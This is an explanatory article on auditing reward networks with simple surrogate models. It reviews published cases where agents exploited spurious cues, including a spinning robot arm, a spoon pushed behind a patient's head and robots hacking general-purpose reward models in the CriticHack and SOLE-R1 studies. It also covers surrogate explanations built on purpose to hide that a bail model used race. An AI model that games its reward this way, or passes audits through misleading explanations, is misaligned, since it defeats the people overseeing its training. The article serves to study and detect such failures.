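# Auditing a reward network with a simple surrogate: when spurious features show and when they stay hidden

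## Reward networks, spurious cues and surrogate models

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, with numerical rewards. The agent acts, receives a reward, and over many trials shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In a video game, a programmer can usually write the reward down, for instance as one point for each enemy ship destroyed. For many other tasks, nobody knows how to write it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that scrambles eggs. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that maximises the formula without giving people what they wanted.

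A reward network is a neural network that replaces a hand-written reward formula. It is trained on examples to output a reward for a state, a transition between states, a whole trajectory or a piece of text. The agent learns from these outputs as it would from the formula.

Analysts cannot read the network's rule off its weights, so they often fit a much simpler model, called a surrogate, to the network's outputs and read that instead. The surrogate is useful for checking a reward only if it shows when the network rewards the wrong thing, and there are good reasons to doubt that it always will.

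### Training a reward network

The most direct way to train a reward network is by regression on rewards that are already known. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, did this for small grid-based mazes and for Atari games. They recorded transitions from an expert agent's play and trained a network to predict the reward the game had given for each one. Such a network isn't needed in practice, because the true reward is already available. It is useful in research because researchers can compare what the network computes with the true reward, without human labelling errors affecting the comparison.

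Where the true reward is unknown, people supply judgements. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked in which clip better things happened. They asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give consistent scores. To turn the choices into rewards they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the sum of the network's rewards over clip A, and r(B) for the sum over clip B. The model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

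P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Chess ratings work in much the same way: the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the network's rewards add up to 2.0 over clip A and 1.0 over clip B. The difference is 1.0, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a person picks A. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable by reducing a penalty, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual choice. The penalty is about 0.31 if the person picked A and about 1.31 if they picked B. If they picked B, training pushes the two totals closer together and then moves B's above A's. Over thousands of pairs, the rewards settle at the values that best predict the choices.

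Reward networks for language models are trained the same way, but with two written answers to a prompt in place of the two clips and usually one score for each whole answer. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most preference tuning still uses Bradley-Terry models. Lambert also points out that the formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to both totals in the example leaves the probability at 0.73. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and neither does the constant term in a simple model fitted to such rewards.

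The formula also does not distinguish between features that always occur together. Suppose an enemy ship explodes and a light flashes in clip A, and neither happens in clip B. One network adds 1.0 to the reward for the explosion, and another adds 1.0 for the flash. Both predict the choice of A with probability 0.73. If the two events coincide throughout the training data, both networks have the same penalty on every pair, so the comparisons give no reason to prefer the network that rewards the explosion.

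### Spurious cues and where they come from

The flash is a spurious cue, meaning an input feature that correlates with the intended reward in the training data but that the reward is not meant to depend on. Spurious cues are a problem throughout machine learning. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) gives the example of a picture of a boat, where the blue background can sway a classifier even though boats need not be blue. Michaud and colleagues adapt a driving example to rewards. A dashboard indicator lights up whenever a human driver brakes, so a network trained on such driving may learn to reward braking when the indicator is on. The driver was braking for some other reason, such as a pedestrian, so an agent trained on that reward would probably be unsafe.

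Spurious cues in reward networks have two main sources, which call for different precautions. The first is an artefact in the input that displays the reward. Atari games show the score on the screen, so a network can predict the reward from changes in the digits alone. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues blacked out the score in all seven of their games, as well as the count of enemy ships in one game and the speedometer in another. Michaud and colleagues left the score visible, and in Seaquest it was the region their network was most consistently sensitive to.

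The other source is a confounder in the preference data, a feature that shares a cause with the behaviour people preferred. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, draw a graph in which some features influence the true reward and others, which they call nuisance variables, do not. The nuisance variables may still correlate with the features that do, either because they share a cause or because of how the data was collected. In one task, where a robot feeds a patient, the network learned to reward the signed offset between spoon and mouth, although it was the distance that mattered. For text, *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) names response length and stylistic bias as factors of this kind.

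An artefact such as a score counter is often easy to deal with once someone has noticed it, because covering it removes nothing the network should use. A confounder, however, tends to be an ordinary part of the scene, such as the position of a spoon. The network needs this information but uses it wrongly.

Ordinary testing catches neither. It measures how many held-back comparisons the trained network predicts correctly, but those comparisons come from the same source as the rest, so the cue works on them too. Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for a reward that has low test error but leads to poor behaviour once an agent optimises it. More data of the same kind doesn't help much either. In experiments with simulated robots in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), two baseline methods improved only marginally with additional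 data and soon plateaued. The paper attributes this to the extra samples reinforcing the reliance on spurious features.

### Surrogate, fidelity and residual

If accuracy on held-out data cannot expose a spurious cue, the analyst has to find out what the network computes. A simple description might be enough. Michaud and colleagues argue that goals are often simpler than the behaviour that achieves them. They borrow an illustration from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city cannot predict a single turn but knows where the car will end up. The true rewards in the simulated robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues were very simple, each a linear function of distances, positions and velocities. The trained network, however, may not compute anything that simple.

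The analyst first chooses concept features, which are human-readable quantities such as "enemy destroyed" or "distance to target", and computes their values for each input. The surrogate is a simple model, such as a weighted sum, a small decision tree or a short formula, fitted to reproduce the network's output from these values alone. In the general recipe given by *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the analyst picks, from a family of readable models, the one that minimizes the sum of its disagreement with the network and a penalty for complexity. The fit does not use human preferences or true rewards.

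The whole arrangement fits in one line:

R(x) = g(c(x)) + e(x).

Here x is the raw input, such as the pixels of four successive frames, and R(x) is the reward that the network gives it. The concept features of that input are c(x), and g is the surrogate, so g(c(x)) is the reward that the simple rule would give. The last term, e(x), is the residual: the network's output minus the surrogate's output on the same input. (Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, split human preference in a similar way, into parts that programs can check or rubrics can express and a remainder.)

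The equation is true by definition, since e(x) is whatever is left over. An analyst can learn from how large this residual is and what it varies with. Suppose a shooting game has two concept features, "enemy destroyed" and "own ship hit", each 1 or 0, and the fitted surrogate is 0.1, plus 0.9 if an enemy was destroyed, minus 0.8 if the player's ship was hit. For a transition with a destroyed enemy and an unharmed ship, the surrogate gives 1.0. If the network gives 1.4, the residual is 0.4. The difference could come from a feature missing from the list, or from a listed feature that acts in a way a weighted sum cannot express, for example if a second kill in quick succession earned more than the first. If the residual were 0.4 whenever some light flashed and about zero otherwise, that would suggest the light as a possible cause.

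If the light flashes exactly when an enemy dies, the fit can remove the residual by raising the weight on "enemy destroyed" from 0.9 to 1.3, even though the network may be rewarding the flash rather than the enemy's death. Masking occurs when the surrogate fits well and shows only legitimate features while the network relies on a spurious cue.

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's. For numerical outputs, the usual measure is R-squared. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) defines it for linear surrogates as one minus the average squared residual divided by the variance of the network's output. A value of 1 means the two agree on every input in the data. At 0.92, the typical residual is still about 0.28 (the square root of 0.08) of the reward's standard deviation, which is easily large enough to hide the effect of a spurious cue.

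Any fidelity figure describes only the audit data, the inputs on which the analyst fits the surrogate and compares it with the network. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using districts in the middle 80% of the income range, and fitted a linear surrogate to it. Fidelity was about 0.65 in that range but 0.29 in the poorest tenth. This matters for a reward network because training pushes an agent towards situations with high reward, which may be rare or absent in the audit data. Agreement on every possible input would remove this problem, but a finite sample cannot establish it.

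A surrogate's fidelity to its network is also no evidence that the reward is right. In another of Eshbaugh's experiments, on medical insurance costs, a surrogate reached a fidelity of 0.92 but predicted the actual costs worse than a linear model fitted directly to them (an R-squared of 0.67 against 0.78). R-squared also weighs errors by their size, whereas an agent responds to the order of its options. Michaud and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by a large positive constant does not change the best behaviour, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change it a great deal.

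### The warning about simplified models

Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos proposed in 2019 to explain reward functions by fitting decision trees to them. Michaud and colleagues objected to this approach and preferred to examine the network directly, because a reward function "may harbor failure modes that are not captured in a simplified model". They gave this as a reason for their choice of method but ran no experiment on it, so it is unclear when the warning applies. A surrogate is simpler than the network, so it must miss some failures, but it might still catch the common ones or leave a trace of the others in the residual.

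Examining the network directly can also miss problems. Michaud and colleagues cautioned that their methods could give "a false sense of security", since they are not guaranteed to reveal a problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, later trained models that verifiably relied on planted cues and tested three kinds of explanation on them: scoring the parts of an input by importance, testing for the influence of named concepts, and ranking the training examples that mattered most. All three were ineffective when the user did not already know what the cue was, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a slight blur of the background. A surrogate over concept features is a different method, but it has the same difficulty, because an analyst who does not suspect a cue will not include it as a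 feature.

The practical danger is that someone approves a reward network for training based on the simple rule. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, measured how persuasive such a rule can be. They built a model that classified defendants as safe or too risky to release on bail, and had it use race and gender, the two features that the law students in their study most wanted left out. Then they fitted simple rule sets to the model's outputs. One omitted race and gender, included features that seemed acceptable, such as previous failures to appear in court, and matched the model's output on 98.2% of held-out cases. Among students who saw that rule set, 88% said they would trust the model enough to deploy it, compared with 9.1% of those who saw the model itself.

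The four conditions had only 41 students between them, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by small groups. Fidelity does not explain it either, because a rule set that did show race and gender agreed with the model on 98.9% of cases, yet only 10% of the students who saw it trusted the model. All the students had read beforehand that the explanations were correlational, not causal. Lakkaraju and Bastani made their rule sets misleading on purpose. An audit of a reward network can mislead unintentionally in the same way, since leaving the cue off the list of concept features has the same effect as prohibiting it.

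A mistake in a reward grows during optimisation because the agent changes its behaviour to collect more reward, whereas a bail model applies its rule to the defendants who come before it. Tien and colleagues found that optimising a misidentified reward drives the agent away from the situations in the training data, towards states where predicted reward is high and true reward is low. In those states the cue no longer indicates the intended behaviour, and a surrogate fitted to ordinary data has little information about them.

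An audit starts with known failures, which the analyst uses to identify what kinds of cue to expect. The analyst then chooses concept features, fits the surrogate and questions the fit even if it is good. The next step is to use partial regression to check whether the residual is related to the part of a suspected cue that the concept features do not predict. Finally, the analyst changes the cue while holding the rest of the input fixed and measures how the network's output changes. Reward models for text need the same steps, but changing one feature of a text without changing the others is much harder.

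## Know the failure: reward networks that learned the wrong cue

Researchers have found wrongly learned rewards in grid mazes, Atari games and robot arms, mostly in simulation. The published cases run from 2017 to late 2026, and in some the wrong cue did surprisingly little harm.

### A reward for a missing goal block

In 2020, Michaud and colleagues trained their networks on the true reward itself, yet some of the networks computed something else.

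One of their mazes was an image of 11 by 11 grey pixels. A goal block appeared at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent received a reward of 1 for covering it and 0 otherwise. The reward network received one image from before each move and one from after it. Both are necessary to compute the true reward because the agent hides the goal block when it covers it, so only the first image shows where the goal is, while the second shows where the agent ended up.

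Michaud and colleagues looked for the pixels that mattered by computing the gradient of the reward, which measures how much the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Nearly all of the sensitivity was to pixels in the second image. A network that uses only that image cannot apply the true rule, but it can exploit the fact that the goal block disappears when the agent reaches it. They guessed that the network gave 0 if a goal block was visible after the move and 1 if none was.

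They tested the guess with hand-made inputs that the maze never produces. With no goal block anywhere, the output was close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. With goals in both corners and the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0 instead of 1. Many goal blocks gave a large negative reward. The gradients had helped them decide where to look, but only altered inputs could separate the two rules, because in the original maze the goal block is missing exactly when the agent is on top of it.

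The wrong rule did little harm in a second maze, which Michaud and colleagues built so that it always had goals in both corners. The network's outputs there were badly off, about 0 at a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. Yet agents trained on these outputs did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, presumably because reaching a goal still gave the highest output. The researchers also describe a maze where the same network would fail completely because an object in it deletes all the goal blocks. The agent would head for that object and earn no true reward. An auditor can therefore prove that a network uses the wrong rule without knowing whether the rule will do damage, since that depends on what the agent can reach.

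### The score display in Seaquest

For Atari games, Michaud and colleagues blurred one patch of the screen at a time and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of blocks, the prediction changed most when they blurred the ball. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine and shoots at fish and enemy submarines, it changed most when they blurred the score display.

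Both games show a score, and the difference comes from when they update it, which isn't obvious from looking at the screens. Seaquest updates the score in the same step in which it gives the reward, so a change in the digits predicts the reward. Breakout updates its score one step later, too late for the change to help predict that reward.

Removing the display confirmed the difference. The Breakout network still output 0 and 1 at the right moments, while the Seaquest network's output became much noisier. Michaud and colleagues then trained agents with and without the display and measured their return, the total true reward an agent collects.

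| Game | Return, trained on true reward | Return, trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score visible | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, score visible | 1746 | 712 |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 |

The evidence that a reward network depended on the score display is the change in the network's own output, not the agent's loss of return. In Seaquest, the agent trained on the learned reward lost 24% of its return when the score disappeared, but the agent trained on the true reward lost 47%, and no reward network was involved in its training. In Breakout, the agent trained on the learned reward lost more than a third of its return, even though the network did not need the score.

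Early work on learning Atari games from preferences took precautions against this problem. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues covered the score and also hid the ends of episodes. A simulation that stops when the robot falls over reveals information about the task even if the agent sees no reward, so they replaced such endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, also covered the score with a black background. The Seaquest result is therefore not evidence that these earlier networks depended on the score display.

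Even with the score covered, the learned rewards were not safe to optimise. Ibarz and colleagues took reward networks from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the real game score collapsed. Christiano and colleagues saw a milder failure in Pong with a reward network trained only on comparisons from the beginning of training. Their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley over and over. They attributed this to the network capturing only part of the true reward, so a bad result after optimisation need not come from a spurious cue.

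### Accurate on comparisons, useless for training

In 2022, Tien and colleagues asked whether networks trained on preferences also learn the wrong rule. They used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, a robot scratches a spot on a patient's arm. The networks received quantities such as positions, joint angles and forces instead of pixels.

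All the preferences were synthetic. Tien and colleagues first trained an expert agent on the true reward, then made it act at random between 0% and 100% of the time, in steps of 20%, to produce behaviour of varying quality. They formed all 52,326 possible pairs from 324 of these trajectories and used the true reward to label the better one in each pair. The test set had 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. They then trained agents for a million steps on each learned reward and compared them with agents trained on the true one.

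| Task | Test accuracy of the network | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

Reinforcement learning sometimes fails even with a perfect reward, but Tien and colleagues showed that the learned reward was at fault here. They scored both sets of agents with it. In Reacher, the agents that failed the task received 45.0 on average and those trained on the true reward received 3.4. The order was the same in the other two tasks, so the failing agents had found the behaviour that the networks rewarded most.

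In Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun very fast. The true reward depends on the distance to the target and the force the motors use, not on joint velocity. But in the training data, states with high velocity had slightly higher rewards, so the network learned a slight positive weight on velocity. If this weight were 0.01 per unit of speed and speeds in the training data stayed below 10, velocity would add at most 0.1 to the reward and would rarely change which trajectory ranks higher. At a speed of 500, it would add 5. A weight that seems negligible on ordinary data can therefore dominate the reward when an agent can increase the feature far beyond its usual range. When Tien and colleagues removed the features that had no influence on the true reward, performance in Reacher improved drastically.

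The error in Feeding is harder to spot, because the network used a feature that it was supposed to use. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth along the line from front to back, negative in front of the face and zero at the mouth. The reward should fall with the distance from the mouth, so it should contain the term −|d|. The network rewarded d itself. As long as the spoon is in front of the face, the two are identical:

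−|d| = d whenever d ≤ 0.

Ten centimetres in front of the mouth, both terms are −10. Ten centimetres behind it, the correct term is still −10, but the network's is +10. Most training trajectories approached the mouth from the front, so the data contained little evidence against the signed version. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. Gradients reveal this error when computed on the right states, because the correct gradient changes sign at the mouth while the network's stayed positive. Removing irrelevant features, which had worked in Reacher, did not help here. Checking only whether a network uses relevant inputs would miss this error, and so might a surrogate whose features include the absolute distance but not the signed one.

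In Itch Scratching, the network made both errors. It gave too much weight to the commands for two of the arm's joints and used a signed offset, and the robot swung the last part of its arm in circles near the itch. The true reward is complicated, because a scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. Tien and colleagues tried more data, larger networks and removing irrelevant features, all without success. Performance rose sharply only when they supplied a feature that indicated whether a scratch had happened. They suspect that networks learn simple correlations involving a few variables when the true reward combines many.

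A missing input can have the same effect. When Tien and colleagues withheld information about the food from the reward network in Feeding, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded in only 4% of attempts. An agent that also lacked this information but trained on the true reward succeeded in 99%, so the reward network needed the information even though the agent didn't.

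In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, a network trained on 780 comparisons gave more reward to a poor agent than to a good one. With 52,326 comparisons, it gave the good agent about four times the reward of the poor one. The true reward in this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the network's inputs. More data can therefore correct a learned reward when the rule is this simple, though it did not do so in the three main tasks.

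### Why the test set missed both errors

The 60 test trajectories in this study came from the same noisy experts as the training data. Some showed arms that folded up, and the network correctly ranked those below arms that reached the target. Apparently none showed an arm folding up and then spinning at great speed, because neither an expert nor a partly random expert does that. The experts also produced few trajectories with the spoon behind the patient's head. On these test trajectories, the wrong rules ranked the pairs almost as well as the right one would have.

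Small differences in accuracy did not reliably predict which network would lead to better behaviour either. In experiments with noisy preference labels, Tien and colleagues found that networks with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than networks with 98.5% that had been trained on less data. They also measured the distance between the learned and true rewards using EPIC, which is 0 when two rewards are equivalent for choosing behaviour. A larger network was slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller one on situations in the training data (0.210 against 0.233), but further away on situations that agents visited during reinforcement learning (0.707 against 0.598). An audit using data from the same source as the training data would therefore have favoured the worse network.

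Collecting new labels as the agent changes probably helps in many cases, but an auditor cannot assume that it has removed a wrong cue. In Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward network was frozen. When people kept comparing clips of the agent's latest play, they could mark exploitative behaviour as bad soon after it appeared. Tien and colleagues also added new labels. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten trajectories from the latest agent, labelled the new pairs, and trained the network and the agent further. The agent still behaved poorly, even though the network's test error stayed very low. They call this a preliminary exploration, and the two studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

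### Cues planted on purpose

In these studies, researchers found the wrong cues after the networks had learned them. Later work planted cues on purpose, which lets researchers measure how often a network adopts one. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks for this in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and calms when it stops. If the agents in the training data walk straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success, though an agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three, the planted cue is the position of the goal or the colour of a key, and the arrangement is misleading in 90% of the training environments.

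The outcome varied with the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. In a task with a row of lava to cross, ordinary preference learning gave a mean return of 8.70 with a spread of 12.83 over five seeds. According to Chen and colleagues, how often the network settled on the spurious goal determined the average. Their own method, which picks the most informative trajectories and sorts them all into one ranking, reached 17.65 with a spread of 1.97, although they say the statistical evidence across tasks is not particularly strong. The variation between seeds matters more to an auditor than the remedy, because two networks with the same design and data can follow different rules, and a clean result for one doesn't show that the other is clean.

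The type of input also matters. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, published in March 2026, reports simulated experiments in which a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the colours were then swapped. When the task was to pick up the cube, a network that received the state of the scene as numbers fell from 98.0% correct comparisons to 54.0%, which is about chance, and a network that received images fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. In a pulling task, the image network fell from 100% to 5.3%, so it was choosing almost entirely by colour. But in a pushing task with the same perfect correlation, the network with numerical inputs lost only about one percentage point. A network trained on perfectly correlated data may or may not learn the wrong cue, so the auditor has to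 test the network because inspecting the data is not enough.

Reward networks can also learn background colour as a cue. The same researchers gave preferred trajectories a blue background and the others a grey one. When they swapped the colours, accuracy in a pushing task dropped to 23.3%. To address this, they ask for a short reason with each preference, such as "the cube is larger", and train the network to base its preference on the part of its internal representation that matches the reason. This raised accuracy after the swap to 79.3%. The preferences and reasons were all computer-generated, and real people might give vaguer ones.

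Reasons help because a choice alone fits many explanations. In an example from *GIFT* (2026), a person shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot may learn to avoid laptops, when the person meant that it should keep liquids away from anything water can damage.

### General-purpose robot rewards in 2026

Many roboticists now use a large model that estimates a robot's progress from video and the task instruction, instead of training a new reward network for each task. Despite their extensive training data, these models also rely on shortcuts. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports that when general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the rewards, most failures were reward hacking, in which the robot found behaviour that raised the predicted progress without solving the task. One recurring error was giving moderate credit to scenes that only looked right because an object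 was close to its destination or lined up with it.

*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, November 2026) reports similar errors on a real robot. The reward came from Robometer, a reward model for robots that outputs a progress value between 0 and 1. In a cup-stacking task, some cups were already stacked at the start, and Robometer predicted progress of about 0.5 before anything had moved. Reinforcement learning with this reward cut the robot's success rate from 45% to 5% over 20 trials. In a pouring task, the prediction rose to 0.77 during a failed attempt because the cup was moving. A human annotator had given that attempt 0.4.

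They then trained Robometer further on examples of failure, collected from guided robot arms, the robot's own attempts, videos of human hands and simulations. Average success over three tasks rose from 40% to between 60% and 73%, depending on the source of the examples. They also checked whether a benchmark of 250 annotated attempts could predict which rewards would work. The correlations with success on the robot were weak (0.40 and 0.24 over 15 cases, neither statistically significant), but the benchmark did reveal that the cup-stacking reward was broken. The test set in Tien and colleagues' study had revealed nothing comparable. One likely reason is that this benchmark's attempts came from two robot policies that had supplied no training data, so they included other kinds of mistakes.

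The most worrying recent case would have passed both usual checks. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Robometer to train a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, and training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points. But the rate of opening the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When they trained with the simulator's own task-completion signal instead, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer attempts rose by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

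The figure of 85% hid the problem because it is an average over two kinds of failure. Before training, about 17% of the failures were wrong-drawer attempts, and against those Robometer gave the success a higher score only 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. The other 83% were attempts that achieved hardly anything, and there the figure was about 91%. Together:

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85.

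The same scores explain why both outcomes became more common. Mild optimisation makes an outcome more frequent if its reward is above the average of the attempts it can replace. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, both far above the average of 0.32 over all attempts. Luo and colleagues turned this rule into a check that needs only the untrained robot's attempts, labelled by outcome and scored by the reward model. The check was right in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made the prediction before training. In one arrangement of a block-stacking task, it predicted a problem, and the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%.

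The effect also appeared on a physical robot. Controllers trained with Robometer in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 8.3% before training and 10.0% for controllers trained on the completion signal. To remove the effect, Luo and colleagues returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position after each simulated attempt, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. Training on these scores raised success about as much as the completion signal did, and wrong-drawer attempts hardly increased. Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the undeserved reward must have come from the wrong drawer.

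## Choose the concept features and fit the surrogate

Before fitting a surrogate, an analyst has to choose a list of features, a type of model and the data to fit it to. The list matters most, because the surrogate cannot include a feature that is not on it.

### Listing the features

The obvious list of concept features contains only what the reward should depend on, such as "enemy destroyed" and "own ship hit". A surrogate with this list shows how much of the network's output a legitimate rule can reproduce, but it cannot show that the network uses anything else. Suppose two inputs differ only in whether a light flashes, and the flash is not on the list. Both inputs then have the same concept features c(x), so the surrogate g(c(x)) gives them the same reward even if the network doesn't, and more data or a better fitting method cannot change this.

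The list should therefore include suspected artefacts too. Many are suggested by known failures: changes in the score display, joint velocities, background colours, and signed offsets as well as distances. The list should also include the time since the start of an episode, because the end of an episode can reveal information about the reward. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, removed the end-of-episode signal from one of their tasks for this reason.

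A realistic list of features can be long. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) describes learning rewards for flying a simulated fast jet and calls the choice of features "crucial". Bewley and colleagues worked with aerospace engineers to define 30 features, including altitude, roll angle, g-force and the distance to a second aircraft. The true reward for chasing that aircraft used only four, so a learned reward could pick up any of the other 26 by mistake.

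A drawback of a long list is that some features will be nearly the same. The aircraft list has both the straight-line distance and the horizontal distance to the other jet, which are almost equal when the two jets fly at similar heights. It probably helps to fit the surrogate twice, with and without the suspect features. If adding them raises R-squared from 0.80 to 0.95, the legitimate features alone do not explain the network's output. If R-squared hardly changes, the suspect features may still matter, because the legitimate features may already be acting as proxies for them.

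### Choosing the kind of model

A linear surrogate gives each feature one weight, which makes it easy to read, but it can only represent straight-line relationships between a feature and the reward. An additive surrogate replaces each weight with a curve and sums the curves. This would help with the feeding robot, whose network rewarded the signed offset of the spoon when it should have penalised the distance from the mouth. With data from both sides of the mouth, the curve for the offset would keep rising past zero, whereas the correct curve would peak at zero. Neither surrogate can represent a reward that depends on a combination of features, such as a bonus for a kill only while the player's ship is undamaged, unless the analyst adds that combination as a feature.

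A decision tree can express combinations of features. In an ordinary, or axis-aligned, tree, each question compares one feature with a threshold, such as "is the altitude below 50?", and each series of answers ends at a leaf with a fixed reward. These trees suit rewards with sharp thresholds, but they need many small steps to approximate a steady slope.

Differentiable trees replace the yes-or-no questions with probabilities, so that gradient descent can train them like a neural network. In the simplest version that Kalra and Brown used, a node computes the probability of going left as

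p(x) = σ(β(w·x + b)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, w holds a weight for every input, b is a constant and β sets how sharp the decision is. The reward is then the average over all leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. With two leaves worth 1 and 0 and a probability of 0.7 for the first, this "soft" reward is 0.7. The "hard" version takes the most probable leaf and gives 1. Only the hard version lets a reader trace a reward back to a few decisions, and even then each decision may mix many inputs.

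These trees can also be hard to train. According to *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025), training all the nodes at once is unstable because a change near the top can alter everything below it. Growing the tree step by step removed the instability and made better use of the available nodes.

The last option is a symbolic formula. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that search human-readable expressions, including equations and if-then rules, for one that fits a trained model. The analyst doesn't have to choose the formula's form in advance, but several formulas may fit about equally well.

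No kind of simple model is best in every case. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) fitted roughly 40,000 simple models to trained agents' policies (their rules for choosing actions). Small neural networks tended to match the original agents best on classic control tasks, and trees on Atari games. Earlier user studies that they cite found trees easier to understand than equations, but a very deep tree can be harder to read than a compact network. For an audit, it seems sensible to fit two or three kinds of model and check whether a suspect feature appears in all of them.

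### Two features that nearly coincide

A tree can leave out the very feature that the network uses. Suppose a network gives 1.0 for a flash of light, subtracts 0.8 if the player's ship is hit, and ignores whether an enemy was destroyed. The screen flashes on both events, as it does in the Atari game Beam Rider. The audit data contains eight transitions:

| Number of transitions | Enemy destroyed | Flash | Ship hit | Network's reward |
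|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | yes | yes | no | 1.0 |
| 3 | no | no | no | 0.0 |
| 1 | no | yes | yes | 0.2 |

The usual algorithm for growing a tree tries every feature and chooses the split that most reduces the squared error. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, use the same criterion. For any group of transitions, let RSS be the sum of the squared differences between each reward and the group's average. The gain from a split is

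gain = RSS(all) − RSS(yes group) − RSS(no group).

The average of all eight rewards is 0.525, and RSS(all) is 1.835.

- **Enemy destroyed:** the four rewards in the yes group are all 1.0, so its RSS is 0. The no group contains 0, 0, 0 and 0.2, with an RSS of 0.03. The gain is 1.805.
- **Flash:** the yes group contains four rewards of 1.0 and one of 0.2, with an RSS of 0.512. The no group's RSS is 0. The gain is 1.323.
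- **Ship hit:** the single reward in the yes group has an RSS of 0, and the other seven have an RSS of about 1.714. The gain is about 0.121.

The algorithm therefore splits on "enemy destroyed", which the network ignores. This split alone gives an R-squared of 0.98. If the algorithm then splits the cases where no enemy was destroyed on "ship hit", the tree reproduces all eight rewards exactly without using the flash.

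A tree that splits on the flash first and the hit second also reproduces them exactly. The two trees disagree only on transitions missing from the data, such as a destroyed enemy without a flash, for which the earlier tree predicts 1.0 and this one predicts 0. So if a feature is absent from a tree, that is weak evidence that the network ignores it.

Linear models have the same problem. Two formulas fit the table perfectly:

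reward = 1.0 × flash − 0.8 × ship hit

reward = 1.0 × enemy destroyed + 0.2 × ship hit

The first formula is the network's actual rule. A common way to keep a linear model simple is to penalise the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1.8 for the first formula and 1.2 for the second, so the penalty favours the wrong one. One clue that the second formula is wrong is that it appears to reward the player for being hit.

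Analysts should refit the surrogate on resampled data to see how stable its choice of features is. For each refit, they draw eight transitions at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and grow a new tree. About 34% of such samples, or (7/8)⁸, omit the transition with the hit. In those samples, "enemy destroyed" and "flash" are identical, so their gains tie and the software chooses between them by column order or at random. If it chooses at random, the flash will be at the top of about one tree in six. An analyst who sees this should treat the two features as interchangeable and report them as a pair.

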